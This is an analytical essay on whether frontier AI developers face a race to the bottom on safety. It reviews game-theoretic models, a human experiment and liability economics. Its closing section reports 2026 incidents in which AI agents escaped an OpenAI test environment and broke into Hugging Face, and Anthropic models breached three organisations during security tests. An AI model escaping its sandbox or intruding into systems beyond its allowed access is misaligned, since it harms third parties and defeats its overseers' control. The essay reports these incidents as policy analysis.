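# How closely the frontier AI industry matches the conditions for a race to the bottom

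## What a race to the bottom is and how to test for one

In a race to the bottom, competitors keep lowering a standard because each fears losing ground to the others, until all of them are below the standard they would have chosen together. In American company law, the idea goes back at least to 1933, when Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis complained that states were competing for corporations by loosening their rules. He described the contest as one of laxity. Later writers applied the phrase "race to the bottom" to tax rates, labour law and pollution limits.

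In the AI industry, the standard that could fall is safety, which covers how thoroughly a company tests a system before release, how much it spends on making the system reliable and hard to misuse, and whether it will delay or drop a product that fails. Some of the companies have raised this concern themselves, including OpenAI, which wrote in its Charter that it feared the late stages of AI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes that line and argues that competition could drag the leading developers into a race to the bottom, even if none of them intends it.

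### Why fast competition is not enough

Competition between companies usually benefits the public. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a price war as a contrast to a race to the bottom. In a price war, every seller would prefer high prices, but they all undercut each other and customers pay less. A race to the bottom on safety has the same structure but harms the public, because safety ends up below the level that is good for society. It also ends up below the level the companies themselves would prefer.

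That last clause is easy to overlook, but the whole test depends on it. If companies would cut safety just as far under a binding agreement with one another, the public may have a serious problem, but helping the companies coordinate will not fix it.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release similar systems. Each can test its system fully and release it later, or cut corners.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
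|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A cuts corners | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In a simple example, companies A and B each choose between taking care and cutting corners. If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by taking care and 2 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 2 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to take care does not help, since each company gains by breaking it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these numbers for rival states deciding whether to rush towards human-level AI, and warns against reading much into them beyond their order.

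Suppose instead that customers can see which company is less careful and take their business elsewhere, so that the payoff from cutting corners alone falls from 4 to 2. If B takes care, A now does better by taking care too (3 against 2), and neither company has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is also about states, distinguishes the two games by their equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only a bad equilibrium, in which neither side cooperates, while the trust dilemma also has one in which both do.

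Caution is then stable, though nothing guarantees it. A company that expects its rival to cut corners should still cut corners (2 against 0), so a good deal depends on trust. Askell and colleagues give the rule: taking care is rational when its expected payoff, given the probability *p* that the rival takes care, exceeds the expected payoff of cutting corners. In the original table that requires

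3*p* > 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which holds only if *p* is above 2, and no probability is. With the changed payoff the condition becomes 3*p* > 2, so company A should take care if it thinks B at least slightly more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If mutual corner-cutting also became less attractive, paying 1 instead of 2 (perhaps because an accident at either company would bring regulators down on both), the threshold would drop to one half. The exact thresholds are only as good as the invented numbers. The direction of each change is sturdier.

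From outside, a race to the bottom can look identical to Deadlock, a game in which both players cut corners and neither regrets it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race in which each player gets a payoff of 2 from a round of mutual unsafe development and 1 from a round of mutual safe development. This game is a Deadlock unless habitual corner-cutting carries more than about a 13 per cent risk of losing everything, at which point it becomes a dilemma. Among players who never change course, corner-cutting then remains the only equilibrium until the risk reaches about 52 per cent, when mutual caution also becomes stable. Strictly speaking, the game is a race to the bottom only between those two figures, where both players would be better off if both were careful, but each still gains by cutting corners.

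Companies can behave the same way in Deadlock as in a dilemma, so an observer has to infer what they would choose if they could bind one another. Evidence includes the rules they lobby for, the promises they make on condition that rivals match them, and how they behave when no rival is close.

### What normally holds product safety up

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't normally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and two colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, think the most likely explanation is that companies in older industries have been made to bear the cost of the safety failures they cause. This happens mainly through three mechanisms.

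Customers, courts and regulators all reduce the reward for cutting corners on safety. Customers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it, and those who pay extra for safety reward care. A company with a record of failures also loses its reputation. Courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators either forbid skimping or penalise it. Together they raise the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. Industries sometimes add their own rules, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues note that the nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator that can impose real sanctions backs it.

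Each of these supports can fail, and AI strains all of them. Customers need information, but a passenger cannot inspect aviation software. The buyer of a neural network is no better off, because even the engineers who built it cannot fully explain its decisions. People can learn about ordinary products by waiting for accidents, but that works poorly if an early accident might be irreversible.

Liability works best when the injured person can identify the company responsible and that company can pay. Many harms fall on bystanders. The brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 put pedestrians and other drivers at risk, along with the owners. Some harms from AI, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that no single company is an obvious defendant. The cost of a very large harm can exceed everything a company and its insurer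 own, and any damage beyond that costs the company nothing.

Regulation requires officials who understand the technology, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. If progress comes in sudden jumps, a developer might also gain an enormous lead before customers, courts or regulators have reacted.

Askell and colleagues offer this as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, though they grant that latecomers often do better. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they say they don't believe this. Their paper is also seven years old. Investigators can use it to decide what to examine in the industry of 2026, but they still have to check whether its conditions hold.

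### The six conditions

Six facts about an industry push its payoffs towards the prisoner's dilemma.

1. External harm matters because a company that cuts corners keeps the whole gain while other people pay most of the bill.
2. Unverifiable safety matters because customers cannot reward care they cannot see, and rivals cannot rely on a promise they cannot check.
3. Concentrated payoffs matter because the more of the reward goes to whoever arrives first, the more a careful company loses by arriving late.
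4. The number of rivals matters because every additional company near the front is one more that can break an understanding.
5. Hostility matters because someone who regards a rival's victory as a disaster will run a greater risk of accident to prevent it.
6. Thin finances matter because a company that cannot survive a delay cannot choose one.

Thin finances are the least well-sourced of these conditions. Askell and colleagues say that responsible development takes time and money, but the five factors they list as governing cooperation are trust and the four payoffs in the table, not lack of money. The condition rests on the inference that a company close to insolvency can be expected to treat coming second as ruin.

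A race to the bottom requires harm that falls mostly on parties other than the company causing it but still hurts the industry as a whole. If outsiders bore *all* the damage, the companies would have no shared reason to want more safety, and they would be in Deadlock. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of harm. In the model, a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out every developer's stake, but each counts only its own share of the loss.

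### The companies in question

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is among the most capable in existence or within a few months of them. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, provide a usable list for late 2026. Gan names the six signatories of September 29 as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is there mainly as a chip supplier, which leaves five developers. Signing does not prove that a company's models are near the frontier, and no Chinese company signed, so the list may include some American firms that don't qualify and omit some Chinese firms that do.

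### How to grade a condition

For each of the six conditions, we choose an observable indicator that would look different if the condition failed to hold, and check its most recent figures. We then look just as hard for evidence that points the other way. Finally, we grade the condition as met, partly met or not met, and name the evidence that would change the grade.

A sensible indicator of a company's finances is how many months of spending it could cover if its next model came late. Two years would suggest plenty of slack and count against the condition. Evidence for the condition might be that the company has signed data centre contracts it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing, or that its rivals could wait twice as long. Given evidence on both sides, a grade of "partly met" would be reasonable, and a cancelled contract or a failed funding round would be grounds for revising it.

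"Met" means that the condition holds for most of the frontier developers and that the contrary evidence does not seriously weaken it. "Partly met" means that it holds for some companies and not others, or that good evidence points both ways. The grades are not probabilities, and adding them up would be a mistake because one condition can matter more than three others. Even six grades of "met" would not prove that a race to the bottom is under way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms interested only in profit can hold each other to a safe pace when the risk of disaster is high enough, so companies' behavior has to count as separate evidence.

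### Three ways to get it wrong

The most common error is to infer a race to the bottom from speed. New models arriving every few weeks show that companies are competing hard, but they do that in healthy competition too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that evidence for one step in a causal chain does not support the rest. Evidence of a race to the bottom must also show that safety fell, that competition made it fall, and that the companies would jointly have preferred otherwise. Speed can itself reduce safety. Gan's model holds each developer's safety effort fixed, and racing is still more dangerous than a common pace because safety research has had less time to accumulate when each new level of capability arrives. Even then, someone still has to show that the rivals would all rather go slower.

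Another error is to count one fact under two conditions. An investment of tens of billions of dollars in a developer suggests that investors expect a huge prize for the leaders, which supports the condition on concentrated payoffs. It also gives the company money it can use to be more careful, which undercuts the condition on thin finances. An assessor who can count the deal under either condition, or both, can get the total he wants. He should count each fact under the condition it bears on most directly and at most mention it elsewhere.

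Outdated evidence is also a common source of error in this field. In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that no race to human-level AI was under way. They cited modest government investment, the free movement of staff between leading laboratories and countries, and the many frontier models that anyone could download. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026 the heads of several leading American developers were publicly supporting a deliberate slowdown. The 2025 judgement was more about states than companies, and parts of it may well still hold, but all three indicators need to be checked again before anyone relies on them. The remark by Askell and colleagues that little regulation was aimed at AI also needs checking, because it described 2019.

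## What models and experiments say each condition does

In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one of the six conditions while holding the others fixed, which is impossible in a real industry. But every result depends on the modeller's assumptions about what a race is, and small differences in those assumptions can reverse a finding, including whether an extra rival makes things worse.

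### A leader with a gap to defend

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, very simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, however careful the losers were.

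A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind which team succeeds safely, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a lead *L*. Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's choice of safety in a line, and the algebra behind it is short. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the runner-up can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *L*, and it can then expect a payoff of about *s* − *L*. Overtaking therefore pays when

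*s* − *L* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.

The leader's expected payoff is *s*, so it chooses as much safety as it can without tempting the runner-up. That level is *s* = min(1, *L*/*e*), which means complete safety if *L*/*e* is 1 or more.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity *e* is 1, it can set safety no higher than 0.2 without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. At *e* = 0.4, it can set safety at 0.5. The runner-up could then win by dropping to 0.3, for a 30 per cent chance of a payoff of 1. But letting the leader win gives it a 50 per cent chance of a payoff of 0.6, which is worth the same. At *e* = 0.2, the leader takes every precaution.

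More rivals raise the risk of disaster because they shrink the leader's average lead. If *n* teams draw their capabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the values divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the average gap between the top two teams is 1/(*n* + 1). When enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so average safety is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The paper's general formula gives risks of disaster of two-thirds and five-sixths for these cases. Lower enmity can outweigh extra rivals, because by the same formula five teams with enmity of 0.4 run a 60 per cent risk, compared with 67 per cent for two teams with enmity of 1.

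"Enmity" (*e*) is also close to 1 for a company that bears its rivals no ill will but would earn nothing if one of them won, so the model cannot separate hostility from concentrated payoffs. The model also has no bystanders, since every team suffers any disaster in full, and no money. It therefore does not cover cases where most of the damage falls on the public or where a team is running out of money.

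### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case where no team knows even its own capability. All teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also makes the team's own victory less safe, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 1/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

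If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas, with capabilities between 0 and 1, gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.4 | Five teams, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
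| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 52% | 68% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 35% | 60% |

Ignorance is safest in every column of the table, but at low enmity, teams that know only their own capability run a greater risk than teams that know everything. This exception appears in the body of the paper, but according to the abstract, danger simply rises with knowledge. At *e* = 1, the two kinds of knowledge are equally dangerous until capability matters more than the table assumes.

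The model also varies how much capability matters. If capabilities range from 0 to 6 while safety still ranges from 0 to 1, cutting corners on safety gains a team little, because few rivals will be close enough for it to change the result. The risk therefore falls regardless of what the teams know.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 effectively did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that publish their scores on shared benchmarks are closer to the bottom row.

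All this concerns knowledge of capability, whereas the second condition is about whether anyone can check safety. An inspector who confirms that a rival runs its tests properly may reassure competitors in a way that a benchmark table does not. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race as a decision about when to invest under uncertainty, finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. In theory, then, whether more openness means more safety depends on what becomes visible and when.

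### Launching too early, and waiting too long

The companies in section one's examples chose between taking care and cutting corners. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies that choose a launch date instead, which is closer to a decision a real company makes.

Two companies each have a system that may be unsafe. Each can launch in period one, or spend that period on internal "beta" tests and launch in period two if the tests find nothing. The tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they can miss an unsafe one. Launching reveals whether a system is safe, and a company withdraws its system if it is not. If only one company launches early and its system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other launches. The two systems' risks may also be correlated, because companies use similar methods to build them, so a flaw in one makes a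 flaw in the other more likely.

Choi and his co-authors call it a race to the bottom when both companies launch early even though their combined profit would be highest if neither did. This is nearly the same as the test in the previous section, except that it uses profit in place of everything the companies care about.

The simplest case has perfect tests, so that an early launch teaches nobody anything they could not have learned in private. Suppose that a system has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, that a safe one earns 1 in each period, and that an unsafe one costs its maker 5. An untested launch then loses 0.2 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5). Suppose also that an early launcher keeps 80 per cent of the market and that both periods count equally. The numbers are invented, but the model's formulas turn them into these payoffs for one company:

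| What happens | Independent risks | Correlated risks (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| It launches early, the rival waits | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| It waits, the rival launches early | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Both launch early | 0.38 | 0.34 |

With independent risks, this is a stag hunt. A company that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too (a payoff of 0.48, against 0.47 for launching early), but one that expects its rival to launch early does better by launching early as well (0.38 against 0.29). If each expects the other to launch early, both do, and each gets 0.38 instead of the 0.48 it would get if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "FOMO", the fear of missing out.

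Correlated risks turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which launching early is better whatever the rival does. This happens even though the companies' greed and the size of the head start stay the same. Correlation raises the chance that both systems are safe, here from 64 to 72 per cent, and a head start is worth most when both companies end up in the same market.

The general rule compares the average loss from an untested launch, which is 0.2 in the example, with the gain from getting in first. That gain is the chance that both systems are safe times the extra market share, or about 0.19 (0.64 × 0.3) when risks are independent. Both companies launch early if the gain exceeds the loss, and both wait if the gain is less than half the loss. In between, either outcome is possible.

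The "half" comes from assuming that when both companies launch, each serves half of the market and therefore pays half of the liability. That is reasonable for many small injuries, but much less so for one catastrophe, where a company's liability wouldn't necessarily shrink because its rival also had customers. If each company paid the full 5, the bad equilibrium in the independent case would disappear.

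The liability figure also shows how a race to the bottom differs from the Deadlock of the previous section. The risks are still independent, and only the cost of an unsafe system to its maker varies. When that cost is below 4, an untested launch makes money on average, so both companies launch early and neither regrets it. Between 4 and about 5, both launch early even though both would prefer that both waited. From about 5 to about 6, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do, and above 6 both wait. Making companies pay for some of the damage can therefore turn a Deadlock into a race to the bottom. This leaves the public no worse off and gives the companies a reason to want an agreement.

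The model also produces the opposite failure. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, so that one company's launch reveals whether the other's system is safe, while beta tests catch only three unsafe systems in four. Let the chance of an unsafe system be 24 per cent, keep the liability of 5, and let an early launcher keep 60 per cent of the market. Both companies would make 0.16 if both launched early and about 0.12 if both waited. But a company that waits while its rival launches makes 0.30, because it gets the result of the experiment for nothing. So neither goes first. (The companies are worse off for the delay. Whether the public is worse off depends on how much of the harm the 5 leaves out.)

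In the general model, as a technology gets riskier, the outcome moves from a race to the bottom to too little early launching, and then to a point where nobody would launch early even under an agreement. A bigger first-mover advantage and stronger correlation both make the race more likely, while better testing has no consistent effect. These results assume that a company can stop the harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it. That assumption fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download and keep their trained parameters.

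Choi and colleagues think that a liability rule which balances uncompensated harm against uncaptured benefit can align the companies' joint interest with the public's, but that each company would still be tempted to get ahead of the other. Where fear of missing out drives the rush, they see a case for direct risk-based regulation, such as the EU's AI Act.

### Whether one more rival makes it worse

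Choi's model has only two companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the most relevant recent work on how the number of firms matters. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down.

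If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a losing bet for them. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with a different kind of model and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

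Firms in that position would give something up to be bound by common rules, so this is a race to the bottom in the strict sense. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a company that asks for industry-wide rules while spending billions on development may be acting in its own interest, since common rules would relieve the pressure to keep pace. The model does not rule out the more cynical explanation that such a company wants to hobble its competitors. One would have to look at the content of the rules to tell which explanation is right.

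But one of the three economists had earlier published nearly the opposite. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its own system, and a looser system is a stronger competitor. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest system anyone builds. If there is no catastrophe, the developers' relative strengths decide who wins.

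A developer that restricts its AI more than its loosest rival does gives up some chance of winning without making the world any safer. So in equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction, and the one that most wants to win determines which levels can last, even if the rest are cautious. If a small advantage in strength decides the winner, every developer drops all restrictions, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

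Going from one developer to two creates the danger. Polborn finds that adding more developers after that reduces recklessness, because being slightly less careful is then less likely to change who wins. The temptation to be reckless is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This expression falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five.

Polborn states this in his abstract without a qualification that the mathematics needs. With more developers, each also expects a smaller share of the prize and so has less to lose from a catastrophe. In his condition for equilibrium, two developers are worse than three only if the keenest developer values winning less than avoiding the catastrophe. That is a mild assumption if the catastrophe is human extinction. But Polborn also applies the model to lesser catastrophes, such as a sudden loss of most traditional jobs,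 and a company might well value winning more than avoiding that.

The two papers differ because they model different races. In the earlier one, restraint reduces only a developer's competitive strength, and every developer ends up with a product in the market. In the later one, safety and speed draw on the same limited resources, and success depends on arriving first. Frontier companies resemble both, since they sell rival products side by side and also have to decide how much computing power to give to safety work. Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree with the later paper, but they find an exception. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At enmity of 0.5, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 6, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to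 0.5 per cent with five.

The number of frontier developers is therefore a poorer measure of danger than it seems. In all the models, a race is more dangerous than a monopoly, but whether a fifth company adds to the danger depends on how the companies compete.

### Money, patience and promises

Two models are relevant to the condition about thin finances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more capable firm's technology exceeds the level known to be safe, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. In one equilibrium, equally capable firms both pause when they are slightly past the safe level and race when they are far past it. The danger rises more and more slowly as firms move further past that level, which is presumably why a firm far past it has less to gain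 from stopping.

Patience, faster safety research and a higher risk of disaster all favour pausing, though racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as development can. A company that may be insolvent next year is probably impatient, so the result about patience gives the condition some theoretical support.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds the critical number described above, extra resources may make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a small industry and improve it in a large one.

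The same paper identifies several other policies that could help. Mergers can help by reducing the number of racers. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed can also help, even though it adds a competitor, because private firms respond by becoming more cautious. And if a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down as well, possibly to everyone's benefit. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, where one company's restraint only gave the other an opening, the firms here can adjust their speed by degrees, and each has less reason to hurry when the other is going slowly. The effect depends largely on whether rivals can check the commitment.

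### People in the place of companies

All of these results assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In an online experiment from July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race. They recruited paid participants through Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 people, 44 per cent of them from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland.

Each participant played a company in a two-company race, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company one step forward and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Each round also paid out at once:

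| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of stopping before each further round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, which the two players split if they tied. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

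The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected participants to behave differently when the maximum risk was 60 per cent than when it was 90 per cent, but found no difference (*t* = −0.01). They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

The clearest pattern in players' choices was imitation. When a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high as when the rival had chosen Safe, if the two were level and the player had last chosen Safe. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the study's title refers to, is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but the result was barely significant (*p*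 = 0.048) and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate instead linked a lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

Fernández Domingos and Han say that these patterns are exploratory and do not isolate cause and effect. More fundamentally, the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful, because everyone had a rival and the prize never changed. It varied only how much players stood to lose from their own carelessness, which never harmed anyone else.

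The rules also give players a strong incentive to cut corners a little. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe can expect 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with a 10 per cent risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points. This incentive may partly explain why Unsafe choices stayed common even in the high-risk group, though real races are seldom so close that one lapse decides the outcome.

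To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try another at random. Han and co-authors have used such models to study AI races since 2020, examining how incentives, regulation and differences between developers affect the spread of unsafe behaviour. Many earlier models left out players who respond to what a rival has just done. The new one includes four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival, and start unsafe and then copy the rival.

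When players copy success closely, "always unsafe" does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, "start unsafe and copy" at 60 per cent, and "start safe and copy" at 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, two players who start unsafe and copy each other play unsafe in every round. In a nine-round race each can expect about 27 points, less than half of the 59 that two careful players would get. Mutual caution is stable at that level of risk among players who never change course, but the option of starting unsafe and then switching to safe undermines it. The model fits the participants' behaviour best with weak copying of success and plenty of random choice, so it captures the broad pattern but leaves a lot of individual behaviour unexplained.

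The experiment bears on the condition about verifiable safety because players could see each other's previous choices, accumulated risk and progress, which is more than any AI company can see of a competitor. They still cut corners, and were more likely to do so when they had seen a rival do it. However, they had no way to make agreements or punish breaches, which is where verification ought to help most.

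### The predictions side by side

The table gives the direction in which each condition pushes, according to the sources that deal with it.

| Condition | Raises the danger | Lowers it, has no clear effect, or depends | Do the sources disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External harm | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*: well-designed liability deters unsafe deployment | Choi and colleagues: partial liability can turn Deadlock into a race to the bottom, and higher liability ends it. Fernández Domingos and Han: raising the private risk from 60 to 90 per cent had no measurable effect | **Yes**, on how much a higher private cost changes behaviour |
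| Unverifiable safety | No clear support | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*: verification calms development but unsettles the final stage. Armstrong and colleagues: knowledge of *capability* usually adds danger. Fernández Domingos and Han: players who saw everything still cut corners | **Yes**, with the condition as usually stated, though none of these results tests checks that back an agreement |
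| Large rewards for being first | Choi and colleagues; Polborn; Armstrong and colleagues, as part of enmity | None | No |
| Many rivals | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Armstrong and colleagues in most cases | Polborn: beyond two, more rivals reduce recklessness if the prize matters less than the catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues: more teams help when capability matters a lot and is private | **Yes**, directly |
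| Hostility | Armstrong and colleagues; Polborn, if hostility makes one developer keener to win | None | No |
| Thin finances | Fudenberg and Koh, if poor companies are impatient | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: extra money makes AGI safer with few firms and more dangerous with many | **Yes**, when there are many firms |

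## Who bears the cost when a frontier system causes harm

In the previous section's launch-date model, the same two companies raced or waited depending on how much a developer lost by releasing an unsafe system. To judge whether the industry meets the condition about external harm, an assessor has to find out how much damage real systems do and how much of that loss the developer bears.

### Estimating the developer's share

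Total damage includes what victims spend on repairs and investigation, the business they lose, any injuries, and the time public agencies spend on the aftermath. This total is compared with what the developer pays in court awards, settlements and fines, plus the profit it loses when customers leave because of the harm. Fines count even though victims don't receive the money, because the company's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on who receives it.

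A fall in the company's market value reflects all of these costs, because investors value a company less when they expect fines and lost customers. Adding that fall to the other items would therefore count the same money twice. Insurance reduces the developer's share. A payout helps the victim, but the developer pays for it only through its premiums, and a premium that doesn't depend on how careful the developer is gives it no reason to take care.

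How much a developer can expect to pay also depends on how likely a court is to hold it liable. If a system does $100 million of damage, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a court makes the developer pay $50 million, the developer can expect to pay $15 million, or 15 per cent of the damage.

That may or may not be too little, because a developer also keeps only part of the good its product does. Choi and colleagues work out how much liability is enough for a company with no rivals. Its decision about when to launch matches society's if

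external harm ÷ private liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit.

Private liability is what the company pays if its system proves unsafe, and external harm is the rest of the damage. Consumer surplus is what customers gain from a safe system beyond the price they pay.

Suppose an unsafe system causes harm of 10, of which the company pays 1 in liability, while a safe system gives customers a surplus of 8 and the company a profit of 2. The company then launches too early, because it gets a fifth of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. Raising its liability to 2 would make the two shares equal.

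In the model's example of a single launch without testing, society gains on average if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 50 per cent.

| Company's liability | External harm ÷ liability | Company launches if the chance of an unsafe system is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 17% |

The percentages are this high only because, in the example, the harm is no bigger than the benefit. A company that had to pay for everything would hold back systems that society would be better off having. With rivals in the market, even the right liability may not prevent an early launch.

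The argument for charging developers less than the full harm depends on the benefit to customers, so it is weaker for accidents during testing, when nobody is using the product yet. If a test produces no surplus to offset its risks, the developer is liable for all the damage under the formula. Some allowance may still be fair because tests contribute to later products. Liability for testing accidents matters because the main incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies, not during customer use.

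### Three break-ins

In July, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing services, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

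The recorded activity ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days later. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its part on July 21. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

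Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive asked it for $100 million in computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). That figure is only a request, so it would be a mistake to count it as the damage or as a payment by OpenAI.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public learned of the earliest case at least three months after it happened. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, Anthropic and Google made their admissions after OpenAI did, so OpenAI's embarrassment may have prompted them to look for incidents or disclose them.

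There is little sign that Anthropic lost customers or market value because of the breaches. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 30. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, compared with $965 billion in May. The October figure was down from about $2 trillion a week earlier, but the fall came during a wider sell-off in AI shares and after Anthropic had shown investors some of its financial details, so blaming it on the breaches would be a guess. The breaches may still have slowed Anthropic's growth by too little to detect.

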